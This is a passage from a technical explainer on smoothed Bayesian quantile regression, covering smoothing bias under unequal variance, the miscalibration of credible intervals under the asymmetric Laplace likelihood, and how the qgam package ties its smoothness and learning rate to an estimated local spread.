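| 2 | 2.56 | 2.60 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 90.4% | 1,100 observations |

The formula works well when h is small compared with κ(x) and overstates the bias otherwise. As κ(x) goes to zero, the formula grows without limit, but the true bias stays bounded in units of the outcome. The outcome becomes a fixed number, and the fit is that number plus the τ-quantile of the added noise, h log{τ/(1 − τ)}. The curve is therefore 2.2h above the data at τ = 0.9 and 4.6h above at τ = 0.99. These errors become very large relative to the local standard deviation, which is going to zero.

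The bias pushes the curve away from the centre in both tails. A nominal 80% interval from the 0.1- to the 0.9-quantile covers 88% of outcomes where κ is 0.5 and 97% where it is 0.25, but only slightly more than 80% where it is 2. The smoothed fit is too wide in quiet conditions, like the best constant-spread forecast, but without also being too narrow in noisy ones, as that forecast is, so its average coverage is too high. An overall coverage check can therefore detect the fault if enough of the data come from quiet conditions.

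### Why one level of smoothing cannot suit every condition

A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one if its variance is low enough. Suppose the forecaster estimates the 0.9-quantile separately in each row of the table, from n independent observations. Where κ is 1, the usual large-sample formulas give a mean squared error of about 2.92/n for the exact pinball loss and 2.10/n + 0.0065 for the ELF loss with h = 0.2. The 0.0065 is the squared bias, which does not shrink with n as long as h stays fixed. The ELF loss therefore gives the lower error until n reaches about 130.

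This threshold grows roughly with the cube of κ(x), so it differs greatly between quiet and noisy conditions. With 100 observations in each, smoothing by h = 0.2 lowers the mean squared error by about 15% where κ is 2 and about 6% where κ is 1, but multiplies it by about 3.5 where κ is 0.5. A smaller h would prevent this increase in the quiet conditions but lose most of the gain in the noisy ones. Under the location-scale model, the best h is proportional to κ(x), which is why a varying-scale fit lets h change with x.

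Smoothing by a constant amount also distorts the shape of the curve when the spread varies. If the noise has the same distribution at every x, the bias is the same everywhere. He et al. and Fernandes et al. show that, in a linear model, the leading term of this bias affects only the intercept, so the estimated effects of the covariates remain correct. With unequal variance, the curve moves most where the outcome varies least. In the table, the correct 0.9-quantile is four times as far from the mean where κ is 2 as where it is 0.5, but the smoothed fit is only 3.3 times as far. A location-only fit thus tends to understate differences in spread that a forecaster may want to measure.

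More data reduce the bias, as long as h shrinks as the sample grows. The best h for the ELF loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size. A thousand times as many observations would cut h to a tenth and the bias to a hundredth, while the standard error would fall only to about a thirtieth. A location-only fit that follows this rule therefore still converges to the true quantile, and its smoothing bias eventually becomes negligible relative to its sampling error. The bias matters mainly when observations are few or some conditions are far less variable than others.

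### Skewed outcomes and the package's own checks

With skewed noise, the quantile furthest into the tail may not have the largest bias, because the formula depends on how steeply the density changes relative to its height. The qgam paper illustrates this with 1,000 simulated outcomes with right-skewed gamma noise (shape 4). As h increased, the fitted 0.95-quantile moved up, the 0.05-quantile moved down and the median hardly changed.

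For this distribution, with h = 0.36, the formula predicts a bias of about +0.13 at the 0.95-quantile, +0.04 at the median and −0.26 at the 0.05-quantile. The bias is largest at the low quantile because the density rises steeply just above zero, the distribution's lower limit. This h corresponds to a bias tolerance of 0.1 in the package, and the paper reports clearly visible bias above that setting.

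The tolerance is an upper limit on the error in coverage. Fasiolo and colleagues prove that smoothing cannot change the share of outcomes below the fit by more than 2 log(2) × h times the highest value of the density. For a normal outcome, this limit is about 0.55h/κ(x). The actual error is usually much smaller. With h = 0.2 and κ = 1, the limit is 11 percentage points, but the error in the table is 1.3 points at the 0.9-quantile. In one of the paper's fits, at the 0.95-quantile of the gamma data, the tolerance was 5 points and the package's estimate of the average error was 0.4 points.

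An average over all observations can hide a large error in a small low-variance region, so the package also plots the error estimates for individual observations. Another plot groups observations by fitted value and shows the share of each group that falls below the curve. A group may still mix low-variance and high-variance conditions, because the two can have similar fitted values.

### The motorcycle data

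The qgam paper uses a classic data set from Silverman (1985) to show how bad the bias can get. The data are 133 measurements of acceleration in simulated motorcycle crashes. The acceleration barely varies during the first 10 milliseconds and then swings widely. Fasiolo and colleagues fitted its 0.9-quantile with a spline, once as a varying-scale fit and once as a location-only fit.

Before 10 milliseconds, the location-only curve lay far above every response, although about 10% of responses should exceed a 0.9-quantile. The lack of responses above the curve is weak evidence of bias on its own, because if a dozen observations fell in that period, all of them would lie below the true 0.9-quantile 28% of the time. The curve's distance from the responses is stronger evidence, because responses that hardly vary should have a 0.9-quantile close to their median.

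The added-noise interpretation explains the gap. If the constant h were 5 units of acceleration, which is small for the violent part of the crash, an unpenalised curve would sit about 11 units above nearly constant responses. In the varying-scale fit, h was only 0.28 at the first observation, which limits the corresponding offset to about 0.6 units.

Besides being biased, the location-only curve had a 95% credible band of nearly constant width, even though the responses determine the quantile far more precisely in the first 10 milliseconds than later.

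The comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because the varying-scale fit changed the learning rate as well as h. A constant learning rate alters the balance between the data and the wiggliness penalty, which may also have affected the curve in the quiet period. The paper attributes the misplaced curve to the smoothed loss, and the direction and location of the error match the formula's prediction.

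They also caution that heteroscedasticity in most data sets is less dramatic than this, and that a location-only model often gives satisfactory results. The bias depends on the square of h/κ(x), which helps explain why. If h gives a bias of 0.02 local standard deviations in typical conditions, the bias is only about 0.08 where the spread is half as large and about 0.3 where it is a quarter as large. At even smaller spreads, the curve soon stops following the data.

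## Why do credible intervals for a quantile have the wrong width?

The learning rate, the weight 1/σ that the fit gives to the loss, sets the width of a credible interval for a quantile curve. Quantile regression itself does not determine that weight, so the interval can have almost any width even when the curve is right. Heteroscedasticity adds a second problem, because no single learning rate gives the right width in both quiet and noisy conditions.

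### A loss without a likelihood

Bayesian inference updates a prior distribution over the unknown parameters with a likelihood, the probability of the data at each value of the parameters. The analyst computes credible intervals from the resulting posterior distribution. Quantile regression has no likelihood because it models only the τ-quantile and leaves the rest of the outcome's distribution unspecified, which is one of its main attractions.

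In 2001, Yu and Moyeed proposed filling the gap with the asymmetric Laplace density,

p(y | x) = {τ(1 − τ)/σ} exp[−ρ_τ{y − μ(x)}/σ].

The logarithm of this density is a constant minus the pinball loss divided by σ, so the curve that maximizes the likelihood also minimizes the pinball loss. But the density is an implausible description of data, because it has a sharp peak at the quantile and its skewness depends on which quantile is being forecast. A forecaster would have to assume that demand is skewed to the right when forecasting its 0.1-quantile and to the left when forecasting its 0.9-quantile. Ji, Lee and Rabe-Hesketh (2024), in *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data*, therefore treat the density as a "working likelihood", useful for finding the curve but not for measuring uncertainty. They add that this problem does not seem to be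 well known. The R package brms and Stata's command for Bayesian quantile regression both use the density, and many applied researchers report the resulting intervals without adjustment.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker removed the need for a likelihood in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013). They argue that a prior p(β) can be updated directly with a loss L:

p(β | y) ∝ exp{−(1/σ) Σ L(y_i, β)} p(β).

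Here β denotes the parameters, such as the coefficients of a spline. The exponential makes the update coherent. Because losses add over observations, their exponentials multiply, so updating on Monday's data and then on Tuesday's gives the same posterior as updating on both days' data at once.

With the pinball loss and a fixed σ, the loss-based posterior is the same as the posterior from the asymmetric Laplace density. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) proves that a loss-based posterior is an ordinary Bayesian one only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that does not involve the parameters. The pinball loss meets this condition because the constant τ(1 − τ)/σ in front of the density does not depend on μ(x). Under the asymmetric Laplace model, σ is a property of the outcome that can be estimated from the data. But in the loss-based update,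 σ only sets how much the loss counts against the prior, and the analyst has to choose it.

With the pinball loss, the posterior mean approaches the ordinary sample quantile as the learning rate grows, and typically approaches the prior mean as the rate goes to zero (*Generative Regression with IQ-BART*, 2025).

### Right centre, wrong width

Take n independent observations under identical conditions and a flat prior. A small error δ adds about ½fδ² to the average pinball loss, with f the density at the quantile, and n times as much to the total. The posterior density is therefore roughly proportional to exp{−nfδ²/(2σ)}. This is a normal density with variance

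σ/(nf).

The interval should instead reflect how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next. The share of observations below the true quantile has variance τ(1 − τ)/n, and dividing an error in that share by f converts it into an error in the quantile. The sampling variance is therefore

τ(1 − τ)/(nf²),

which does not involve σ at all.

Many early applications set σ to 1. For the producer with 1,000 past hours, a standard deviation of 50 MW and a target of τ = 0.9, the correct 95% interval extends about 5.3 MW either side of the estimate. With σ = 1 MW, the posterior interval extends only 1.0 MW either side and contains the true quantile about 30% of the time. If the producer records the same data in gigawatts and again sets σ = 1, the curve is unchanged, but the interval extends 33 MW either side and practically always contains the true quantile.

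The two variances agree when σ = τ(1 − τ)/f, which is about 26 MW here. If the outcome followed the asymmetric Laplace distribution, its density at the quantile would be τ(1 − τ)/σ, so the two variances would always agree.

Estimating σ from the data helps with the choice of units, but the intervals still have the wrong width. The likelihood estimate of σ approaches the average pinball loss, which for normal outcomes is κφ(ξ), smaller than the value needed. With this estimate and constant variance, a nominal 95% interval has coverage of 88% at the median, 75% at the 0.9-quantile, 65% at the 0.95-quantile and 40% at the 0.99-quantile. Fasiolo and colleagues report that a 2013 study by Waldmann and others also found poor coverage under the asymmetric Laplace density, especially for tail quantiles. In simulations by Ji and colleagues with 200 observations, brms, which estimates σ, understated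 the standard error of the intercept at every quantile level and that of the slope at the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles.

More data do not correct the mismatch in width. Both variances shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the posterior converges to the true quantile whatever σ is, but the ratio of the two widths stays the same. An estimate can therefore be consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth, while its interval still has the wrong width. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) makes the same distinction: the peak of the posterior targets the right quantile at any learning rate, but the intervals may be too narrow or too wide.

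A 2013 paper by Sriram and colleagues argued that the error of the asymmetric Laplace posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Michael Guggisberg found a flaw in the argument, which supported only a slower rate. *On posterior concentration rates for Bayesian quantile regression* (Sriram and Ramamoorthi, 2020) later gave sufficient conditions for the 1/√n rate in linear models, including bounded covariates and parameters. The corrections for interval width described below depend on this rate.

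In *A Sandwich Likelihood Correction for Bayesian Quantile Regression*, Sriram (2015) simulated 2,000 observations from four models with σ fixed at 1 and a nearly flat prior. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true coefficients 96–100% of the time in the two models with constant variance, but only 57–83% in the two with unequal variance.

Most of the shortfall in coverage comes from σ = 1 being too small, rather than from the changing variance. In the heteroscedastic model with normal noise, the standard deviation averaged about 8, compared with 1 in the constant-variance normal model. If it had been 8 everywhere, σ = 1 would still have been far too small, and the formulas above would give a coverage of about 64%. Sriram's figures for the heteroscedastic model range from 57% to 72%. Isolating the effect of the changing variance requires a learning rate that is about right on average.

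### Why one learning rate cannot suit every condition

In the location-scale model, the density at the quantile is f₀/κ(x), where f₀ is the density of the noise z at its own τ-quantile. Putting this into the two variances and taking square roots gives

posterior standard deviation = √{σκ(x)/(nf₀)},

correct standard deviation = κ(x)√{τ(1 − τ)/n}/f₀.

The posterior width grows with the square root of κ(x), when it should grow with κ(x) itself. A location-only fit therefore gives intervals that are too wide where noise is low, relative to those where noise is high.

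Suppose the producer estimates the 0.9-quantile separately for quiet hours, which have a standard deviation of 50 MW, and volatile hours, which have a standard deviation of 150 MW, using 1,000 observations of each. The right σ is 26 MW for quiet hours and 77 MW for volatile ones. If the fit uses their geometric mean, 44 MW, for both, the 95% interval for quiet hours extends 7.0 MW either side of the estimate when it should extend 5.3 MW, and the interval for volatile hours extends 12.1 MW when it should extend 15.9 MW. The intervals then contain the true quantile 99% of the time for quiet hours and 86% of the time for volatile ones.

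The table gives the same calculation for other differences in spread, always with σ at the geometric mean of the two correct values.

| Ratio of standard deviations | Width relative to correct width, quiet / volatile | Coverage of 95% interval, quiet / volatile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.05 / 0.96 | 96.0% / 93.9% |
| 1.5 | 1.11 / 0.90 | 97.0% / 92.3% |
| 2 | 1.19 / 0.84 | 98.0% / 90.1% |
| 3 | 1.32 / 0.76 | 99.0% / 86.4% |
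| 5 | 1.50 / 0.67 | 99.7% / 81.0% |
| 10 | 1.78 / 0.56 | over 99.9% / 73.0% |

A difference of 20% hardly matters, but a fivefold difference makes the volatile intervals miss their target almost four times as often as they should. These figures do not depend on τ, on the shape of the noise or, in large samples, on the number of observations. The median is as badly affected as the tails, unlike with constant-spread forecasts.

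Choosing σ to make average coverage exactly 95% would not help much. With standard deviations in the ratio 1 to 3, coverage would be 99.6% in quiet hours and 90.4% in volatile ones, so the volatile intervals would still miss about twice as often as they should.

The remedy is to let σ vary with the spread. If σ(x) = cκ(x), the posterior standard deviation also becomes proportional to κ(x), and the constant c = τ(1 − τ)/f₀ gives the right width at every x.

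The same reasoning applies when all observations share one curve. For a linear quantile, the posterior covariance of the coefficients is σD⁻¹/n and the sampling covariance is D⁻¹VD⁻¹/n, with V = τ(1 − τ)E(xx′) and D = E{f(x)xx′} as before. The two match only if V = σD. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, state the general condition that one learning rate can match the two covariances only if the covariance of the loss's gradient is proportional to the loss's curvature. For the pinball loss, this condition holds if the density f(x) is constant, but generally fails if f(x) varies with x. If σ instead varies with x as σ(x) = τ(1 − τ)/f(x), the gradient's covariance and the curvature both become E{f(x)²xx′}/{τ(1 − τ)}, and the posterior covariance is correct.

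A varying-scale fit has to estimate κ(x), and that estimate will contain errors. The square root reduces their effect on interval width. If the estimate is 20% too low under some conditions, intervals there are about 11% too narrow, and their coverage drops from 95% to 92%. But if the noise changes shape as well as scale, f(x) is no longer proportional to 1/κ(x), and even a perfect estimate of κ(x) leaves some error in the interval widths.

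### Choosing the learning rate by its coverage

The value τ(1 − τ)/f depends on an unknown density, f. Syring and Martin (2018), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, avoid estimating this density by searching for the learning rate whose intervals have the right coverage. The true parameters are unknown, so they estimate coverage with the bootstrap. Their algorithm draws a few hundred new data sets from the observed one, with replacement, and computes a credible interval from each. It then calculates the share of these intervals that contain the estimate from the original data. If the share is above 95%, the algorithm raises the learning rate, which narrows the intervals. If it is below 95%, the algorithm lowers the rate. It repeats these steps until the share is close to 95%.

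They tested the method on median regression with one covariate, using 5,000 simulated data sets at each sample size. The intervals covered both coefficients 95% of the time with 100, 400 and 1,600 observations. They were also shorter than the alternatives. With 100 observations, the average interval for the slope was 0.47 wide, compared with 0.55 for the usual large-sample formula and 0.52 for a fixed learning rate derived from large-sample theory. Both alternatives had 98% coverage.

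The noise in that test had constant variance, the case in which a single learning rate is enough. Syring and Martin warn that scaling cannot correct a posterior with the wrong shape. Their supplement has a heteroscedastic example with 50 observations in each data set, though it is for the mean instead of a quantile. Before calibration, nominal 95% intervals covered the three slopes 87–89% of the time and the intercept 94% of the time. Calibration widened all four intervals by 17–18%. This raised coverage to 93–94% for the slopes, but to 98% for the intercept, which had needed almost no correction.

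Repeating the posterior computation for every bootstrap sample and every candidate rate is slow. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) gives the observations random weights instead of resampling them. The method can then reweight and reuse one set of posterior draws, and it needs new draws only when the old ones become a poor match. For the 0.75-quantile with 100 observations, calibration took 1.1 seconds instead of 53.5, and coverage across the settings tested was 95–97%. The noise was heavy-tailed, but its spread was again constant.

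Average coverage can hide errors in individual groups, so Sugasawa also extends the method to give each group its own learning rate. The test used Huber regression, whose loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, on 20 groups of 15 observations, some with many more outliers than others. With a common rate, coverage was 99.3% in the quarter of groups with the fewest outliers and 96.2% in the quarter with the most. Separate rates reduced these to 94.0% and 91.6%, slightly too low because 15 observations are too few to calibrate a rate reliably. Pulling the separate rates towards the common one gave 96.8% and 94.2%, and made the intervals in the groups with the fewest outliers 22% shorter than under the common rate. These results match the pattern predicted by the two-group calculation, although the test did not involve a quantile. Separate rates also require natural groups,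 whereas an estimate of κ(x) can vary smoothly with temperature or time of day.

### Correcting the covariance after the fit

Another approach leaves the learning rate alone and replaces the posterior covariance once the fit is complete. Sriram and, independently of the learning-rate literature, Yang, Wang and He (2016) based their corrections on the same formula. If C is the posterior covariance matrix from the asymmetric Laplace fit, the corrected matrix is

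{τ(1 − τ)/σ²} C (Σ x_i x_i′) C.

Statisticians call this a sandwich, because one matrix sits between two copies of another. For a single group, C is σ/(nf) and the sum is n, so the arbitrary σ cancels and the formula reduces to the correct variance, τ(1 − τ)/(nf²). If the quantile has a separate value in each group, the formula corrects each interval by its own factor. In large samples, this would change the coverage in the producer's example from 99% and 86% to 95% in both groups. The analyst doesn't need to model κ(x), because C already contains the information about the density.

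Yang and colleagues apply the new covariance directly. Sriram uses it to build a normal likelihood centred on the first posterior mean, then combines that likelihood with the prior to get a second posterior. In his two heteroscedastic models, this raised coverage from 57–83% to 92–97%. Li and He (2021), in *Posterior Inference for Quantile Regression*, extend the approach to models with many irrelevant covariates. They pair the asymmetric Laplace likelihood with priors that shrink small coefficients towards zero, and show that a variance adjustment makes the inference valid in large samples under heterogeneity.

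The cancellation of σ relies on the posterior being close to normal, which can fail in small samples. Ji and colleagues varied σ from 0.1 to 10 in a heteroscedastic model with 200 observations. Uncorrected standard errors were up to 300% too large. Yang and colleagues' correction reduced the error, but the standard errors were still more than 50% too large for some values of σ, especially at the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles.

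Ji and colleagues propose the infinitesimal jackknife instead. It estimates how far the posterior mean would move if one observation counted slightly more, which equals the posterior covariance between the parameter and that observation's log-likelihood. The standard error is calculated from how much these influences vary across observations, using only one set of posterior draws. The method's error stayed close to zero over the whole range of σ. On a classic data set of income and food spending for 235 working-class households, the corrected intervals were about as wide as those from standard non-Bayesian methods, while brms and Stata's Bayesian command gave considerably narrower ones.

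The method also has a version for clustered data, which adds up the influences within each cluster. This is useful in forecasting because the basic sandwich formula assumes independent errors, and errors in neighbouring hours are rarely independent. But Ji and colleagues advise against using the clustered version for extreme quantiles when there are only ten clusters.

### What a corrected covariance leaves unrepaired

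A sandwich correction changes the width of an interval but not the curve at its centre, so any bias in the curve remains. In Ji and colleagues' simulations at the 0.9-quantile with σ = 10, the posterior was so skewed that its mean had a bias of about 0.2, more than twice the jackknife standard error of 0.09. The jackknife intervals therefore covered too little, even though their width was about right. Yang and colleagues' intervals covered 99% instead of the nominal 90% only because their standard errors were about twice the correct size. A smaller σ reduces the bias caused by this skew, and qgam avoids it by using the peak of the posterior instead of the mean.

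Bias from a smoothed loss also remains, such as the 0.15 at the 0.9-quantile in the earlier example with h = 0.2 and κ = 0.5. If the analyst kept that h with 1,000 observations, the bias would be more than five standard errors, and an interval of exactly the right width would almost never contain the true quantile. Tamano and Tomo's more general correction rescales and recentres the posterior draws, and in large samples its results do not depend on the learning rate. Their theory requires a twice-differentiable loss, which rules out the exact pinball loss. It also guarantees coverage only of the value that minimises the expected penalised loss, so if smoothing or the penalty has moved that value away from the true quantile, the corrected interval shifts with it.

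The analyst corrects the covariance only after the fit, so the balance between the data and the wiggliness penalty also stays wrong. With one learning rate, quiet observations get too little weight against the penalty and noisy ones get too much, so the curve tends to be too stiff where the data are precise and too wiggly where they are noisy. In the producer's example, if the data and a normal prior should have equal weight in each group, setting σ to the geometric mean gives the data only 37% of the weight in quiet hours and 63% in volatile ones.

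Finally, a sandwich correction cannot recover precision lost in the fit. Suppose two equally large groups have the same median but standard deviations of 1 and 3. Ordinary median regression weights all observations equally, which makes the variance of its estimate 25% higher than if it weighted each observation by its density f(x). The correction estimates this higher variance accurately but does not reduce it. Setting σ(x) proportional to κ(x) removes the excess because the loss then uses the density weights.

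The two remedies can be combined. qgam, for example, uses a sandwich covariance as the target when it chooses the overall learning rate. An analyst could also apply a sandwich correction after fitting a varying-scale model, to protect the interval widths against errors in the estimated κ(x).

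## How does a quantile model adapt its learning rate and smoothness to the local variance?

The qgam package estimates the scale function κ(x) before it fits any quantile. It then makes both the loss smoothness h(x) and σ(x), the inverse of the learning rate, proportional to that estimate. In conditions where demand varies more, an error of 50 MW therefore counts for less and the loss is smoother. The method of Fasiolo and colleagues works as follows:

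1. Fit a Gaussian additive model for the mean α(x) and standard deviation κ(x) of the outcome.
2. Divide the residuals by the estimated κ(x) and fit a flexible distribution to them.
3. Calculate the smoothness h*(x) that minimises the approximate mean squared error of the quantile estimates.
4. Split h*(x) into a constant λ and a varying σ(x) = σ₀σ̃(x).
5. Search for the σ₀ that gives credible intervals the right width.
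6. For every σ₀ tried in that search, refit the curve's coefficients and wiggliness penalties.

The package carries out steps 1 and 2 once, whichever quantiles the forecaster wants.

### Estimating the spread first

An additive model is a sum of smooth functions, usually one for each covariate. The Gaussian model in step 1 uses one sum for the mean, with the same terms as the quantile curve, and another, usually simpler, for the spread. In their electricity example, Fasiolo and colleagues let mean demand depend on the temperature, a smoothed version of the temperature, the time of year, the day of the week, the previous day's demand and a long-term trend. They let the logarithm of the variance depend only on the smoothed temperature, the time of year and the day of the week.

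Step 2 computes the standardised residuals, z_i = {y_i − α̂(x_i)}/κ̂(x_i), where hats mark estimates. Under the location-scale model these all come from one distribution, so the package can pool the whole data set to learn its shape. It uses the sinh-arcsinh distribution of Jones and Pewsey, which transforms a standard normal variable N into

sinh[{arcsinh(N) + ε}/δ],

and then shifts and rescales the result. Here ε controls the skewness and δ the heaviness of the tails, with ε = 0 and δ = 1 giving back the normal distribution. The fitted distribution supplies the τ-quantile ξ of the noise, the density f at that point and the slope f′ of the density there.

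### How much to smooth

Take n observations made under identical conditions. From the bias formula given earlier, smoothing by h adds a squared bias of π⁴h⁴f′²/(36f²). It also lowers the variance of the estimate from τ(1 − τ)/(nf²) to about {τ(1 − τ) − hf}/(nf²). The sum of squared bias and variance is smallest where

π⁴h³f′²/(9f²) = 1/(nf), or h³ = 9f/(nπ⁴f′²).

For a curve with d coefficients, smoothing lowers the variance in d directions, but if the errors are identically distributed, it biases only the intercept. The total reduction in variance is therefore d times as large as with a single coefficient, for the same bias, so the best bandwidth h has an h³ that is also d times as large.

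The best smoothness must also follow the spread. Multiplying the noise by κ divides its density by κ and the slope of the density by κ². The ratio f/f′² then grows with κ³, and its cube root with κ. This gives the formula in step 3:

h*(x) = [(d/n) · 9f/(π⁴f′²)]^(1/3) · κ(x).

n is the number of observations, and f and f′ are evaluated for the standardised noise z at its τ-quantile. The package sets d to the mean model's effective degrees of freedom, which is the number of coefficients adjusted for the wiggliness penalty. The qgam paper by Fasiolo and colleagues describes the resulting smoothness as proportional to the conditional variance, but the formula makes it proportional to the standard deviation.

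For normal noise f′ = −ξf, so the ratio f/f′² is 1/(ξ²f). At τ = 0.9, ξ is 1.28 and f is 0.1755, and with d = 10 the formula becomes

h*(x) = (3.21/n)^(1/3) · κ(x).

The table shows this for four sample sizes, with the bias and standard error measured in local standard deviations. The standard error is the typical large-sample value for the exact pinball loss with efficient weights.

| Observations | h*/κ | Smoothing bias | Standard error without smoothing | Share of outcomes below the smoothed fit |
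|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 90.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.010 | 0.054 | 90.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 90.0% |

The smoothing bias falls from about a third of the standard error with 133 observations to an eighth with 100,000.

The top row uses the sample size of the motorcycle data, whose fitted 0.9-quantile used about 11 effective degrees of freedom. The formula is least reliable in this row because the theory assumes a large sample, a negligible wiggliness penalty and a small h. At h = 0.2κ, the leading terms predict that smoothing cuts the variance of this quantile estimate by 39%, but the actual cut is 28%.

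The formula's h* also depends on the shape of the noise. With 1,000 observations and d = 10, normal noise gives h* = 0.15κ at both the 0.05- and the 0.95-quantile. Right-skewed gamma noise with shape 4 gives 0.09κ at the 0.05-quantile and 0.21κ at the 0.95-quantile. The value is smaller at the low quantile because smoothing biases that quantile more, as shown earlier. The package therefore estimates the shape of the noise instead of assuming it is normal.

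At the peak of the density, f′ is zero and the formula would give infinite smoothing. If the target quantile is very close to the peak, the package therefore evaluates f and f′ at a slightly different quantile. Heavy smoothing would do little harm at the median of symmetric noise, because the ELF loss at τ = 0.5 becomes a squared-error loss as h grows, and the mean equals the median. With skewed noise, the estimated median would shift towards the mean.

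### One estimate of spread for two settings

The smoothness in units of the outcome is h(x) = λσ(x), so if h varies with x, either λ or σ must vary too. Fasiolo and colleagues keep λ constant and write σ(x) = σ₀σ̃(x), with σ̃ averaging 1 over the observations. This gives

σ̃(x) = κ(x)/κ̄ and λ = h̄/σ₀,

where κ̄ and h̄ are the averages of κ(x) and h*(x) over the data.

Suppose the producer has 10,000 past hours, half of them quiet with a standard deviation of 50 MW and half volatile with 150 MW. The average standard deviation is 100 MW, so σ̃ is 0.5 in quiet hours and 1.5 in volatile ones. With d = 10, the best smoothness for the 0.9-quantile is 3.4 MW in quiet hours and 10.3 MW in volatile ones. If σ₀ is 50 MW, then λ is 0.137, and σ is 25 MW in quiet hours and 75 MW in volatile ones.

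Changing σ₀ to 100 MW would double both values of σ and halve λ, but h would stay at 3.4 and 10.3 MW. The search in step 5 can therefore vary the overall learning rate without changing the smoothness, and it involves only one number.

### Why the learning rate should follow 1/κ(x)

Letting σ(x) follow κ(x) corrects the relative widths of credible intervals, as the previous section showed. It also makes the estimated curve more precise, because 1/κ(x) is the efficient weight for quantile regression.

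Suppose two equally large groups share the same τ-quantile but have different densities f there. The variance of each group's separate estimate is proportional to 1/f², so the most precise average of the two estimates weights each by f². Minimizing the pinball loss already weights each group by one factor of f, because the expected loss curves more sharply where the density is higher. The best weight to apply through the learning rate is therefore the remaining factor of f. Under the location-scale model, this weight is proportional to 1/κ(x).

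Least squares needs different weights, proportional to 1/κ(x)². Its loss has the same curvature regardless of the variance, so the weights alone have to correct for the unequal variance. Using these weights in quantile regression would give the noisy observations too little weight.

The estimate of κ(x) doesn't have to be very accurate for this purpose, because most of the gain comes from knowing roughly which conditions are noisy. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, equal weights raised the variance to 25% above the minimum. Weights based on a ratio of 2 instead of 3 would raise it by only 2%, and weights based on a ratio of 2.5 would raise it by at most 0.4%.

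The efficiency result applies to the exact pinball loss. Fasiolo and colleagues expect the same weights to be near-optimal for the ELF loss, which closely approximates the pinball loss, but they do not prove this.

### Choosing the overall learning rate

To choose σ₀, qgam compares two variances for the fitted quantile at each observation. Write H for the curvature matrix of the total loss, Σ for the covariance matrix of its gradient, and S for the matrix that represents the wiggliness penalty. The posterior covariance of the coefficients and its sandwich counterpart are

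V = (H + S)⁻¹ and Ṽ = (HΣ⁻¹H + S)⁻¹.

Without a penalty, Ṽ reduces to H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹, the sandwich form used in the previous section. For a given curve and penalty, raising σ₀ shrinks H, which widens the posterior, but it leaves HΣ⁻¹H unchanged because H scales with 1/σ₀ and Σ with 1/σ₀². The sandwich variance can therefore serve as a target for the posterior variance.

Let v_i and ṽ_i be the variances of the fitted quantile at x_i under V and Ṽ, and let r_i = ṽ_i/v_i. The package chooses σ₀ to minimise the average of

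√(r_i − log r_i).

The expression under the root comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, for two normal distributions with the same mean. The expression is smallest at r = 1, where the variances are equal. It equals 1.31 when the posterior variance is half the target and 1.19 when it is twice the target, so the criterion penalises overly narrow intervals more than overly wide ones. The square root limits the influence of occasional large mismatches, which can arise where observations are sparse.

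If σ(x) is proportional to κ(x), a single σ₀ can bring every r_i close to 1 under the location-scale model. A location-only fit uses a constant σ, which can't do this when the variance changes. In an example with equal numbers of quiet and volatile hours, the standard deviations are 50 and 150 MW, and the quantile is estimated separately in each group. If we ignore the smoothing and the penalty, the criterion is smallest at a constant σ of about 52 MW. The 95% intervals then cover the true 0.9-quantile 99.5% of the time in quiet hours and 89% in volatile ones. Calibrating the overall learning rate therefore can't replace a variance model when spreads differ this much.

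A correct σ₀ improves both the curve and its intervals, because σ₀ determines how strongly the model weighs the data against the wiggliness penalty. Fasiolo and colleagues also tried choosing σ₀ by maximising an approximate marginal likelihood, as if the data followed the ELF density. In their simulations with constant spread, the root-mean-square error for the 0.95-quantile with 1,000 observations was 0.93 under the likelihood method and 0.72 under the calibration method. For the 0.99-quantile with 10,000 observations, the errors were 0.90 and 0.54, respectively. Interval coverage under the likelihood method was well below the nominal level for most quantiles and did not improve with more data.

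The target variance is hard to estimate in the tails. At τ = 0.99, only about ten of 1,000 observations lie above the curve, and these ten dominate the estimate of Σ. The package therefore blends the usual estimate with a steadier one, which assumes that the size of an observation's pull on the curve is unrelated to its covariates. The usual estimate gets a weight of n_e/p², capped at 1, where p is the number of coefficients and n_e is an effective sample size. With little smoothing, n_e is about 4nτ(1 − τ), or 40 in this example, so for a curve with 20 coefficients the weight would be 10%. The weight rises with the sample size, so the assumption matters less as data accumulate.

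Users can replace the sandwich target with a bootstrap, which refits the curve to resampled data and measures how much it moves. The bootstrap also accounts for part of the bias in the curve. In the same simulations, it came close to nominal coverage for most quantiles with 10,000 observations, while the sandwich version gave slightly wider intervals in large samples. The package manual, *Smooth Additive Quantile Regression Models* (Fasiolo and Griffiths, 2025), lists another option, which chooses σ₀ by its pinball loss on held-out data. This may suit a forecaster who needs the quantile but not an interval around it.

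### Fitting the curve inside the search

Every value of σ₀ tried in step 5 requires a complete fit, so the method has three nested loops. The outer loop searches over σ₀ with Brent's method, which minimises a function of one variable without using derivatives. For each σ₀, the middle loop chooses the strength of the wiggliness penalties by maximising an approximate marginal likelihood. For each set of penalties, the inner loop finds the coefficients that minimise the penalised ELF loss.

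The inner loop replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation around the current curve, solves the resulting weighted least-squares problem and repeats until the coefficients settle. An observation's weight is the curvature of its loss, which is largest when the observation lies on the curve. At a distance of ten times h, the weight is about 0.02% of that maximum. Distant observations still affect the curve through the slope of their loss, and tiny weights combined with substantial slopes can make standard routines numerically unstable. Fasiolo and colleagues modified the calculations to avoid dividing by weights close to zero.

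### What happens if the Gaussian model is wrong

The Gaussian model only tunes the loss, affecting the quantile curve through h(x) and σ(x). The forecast distribution does not have to be normal or even follow the location-scale model. Each quantile gets its own curve and coefficients.

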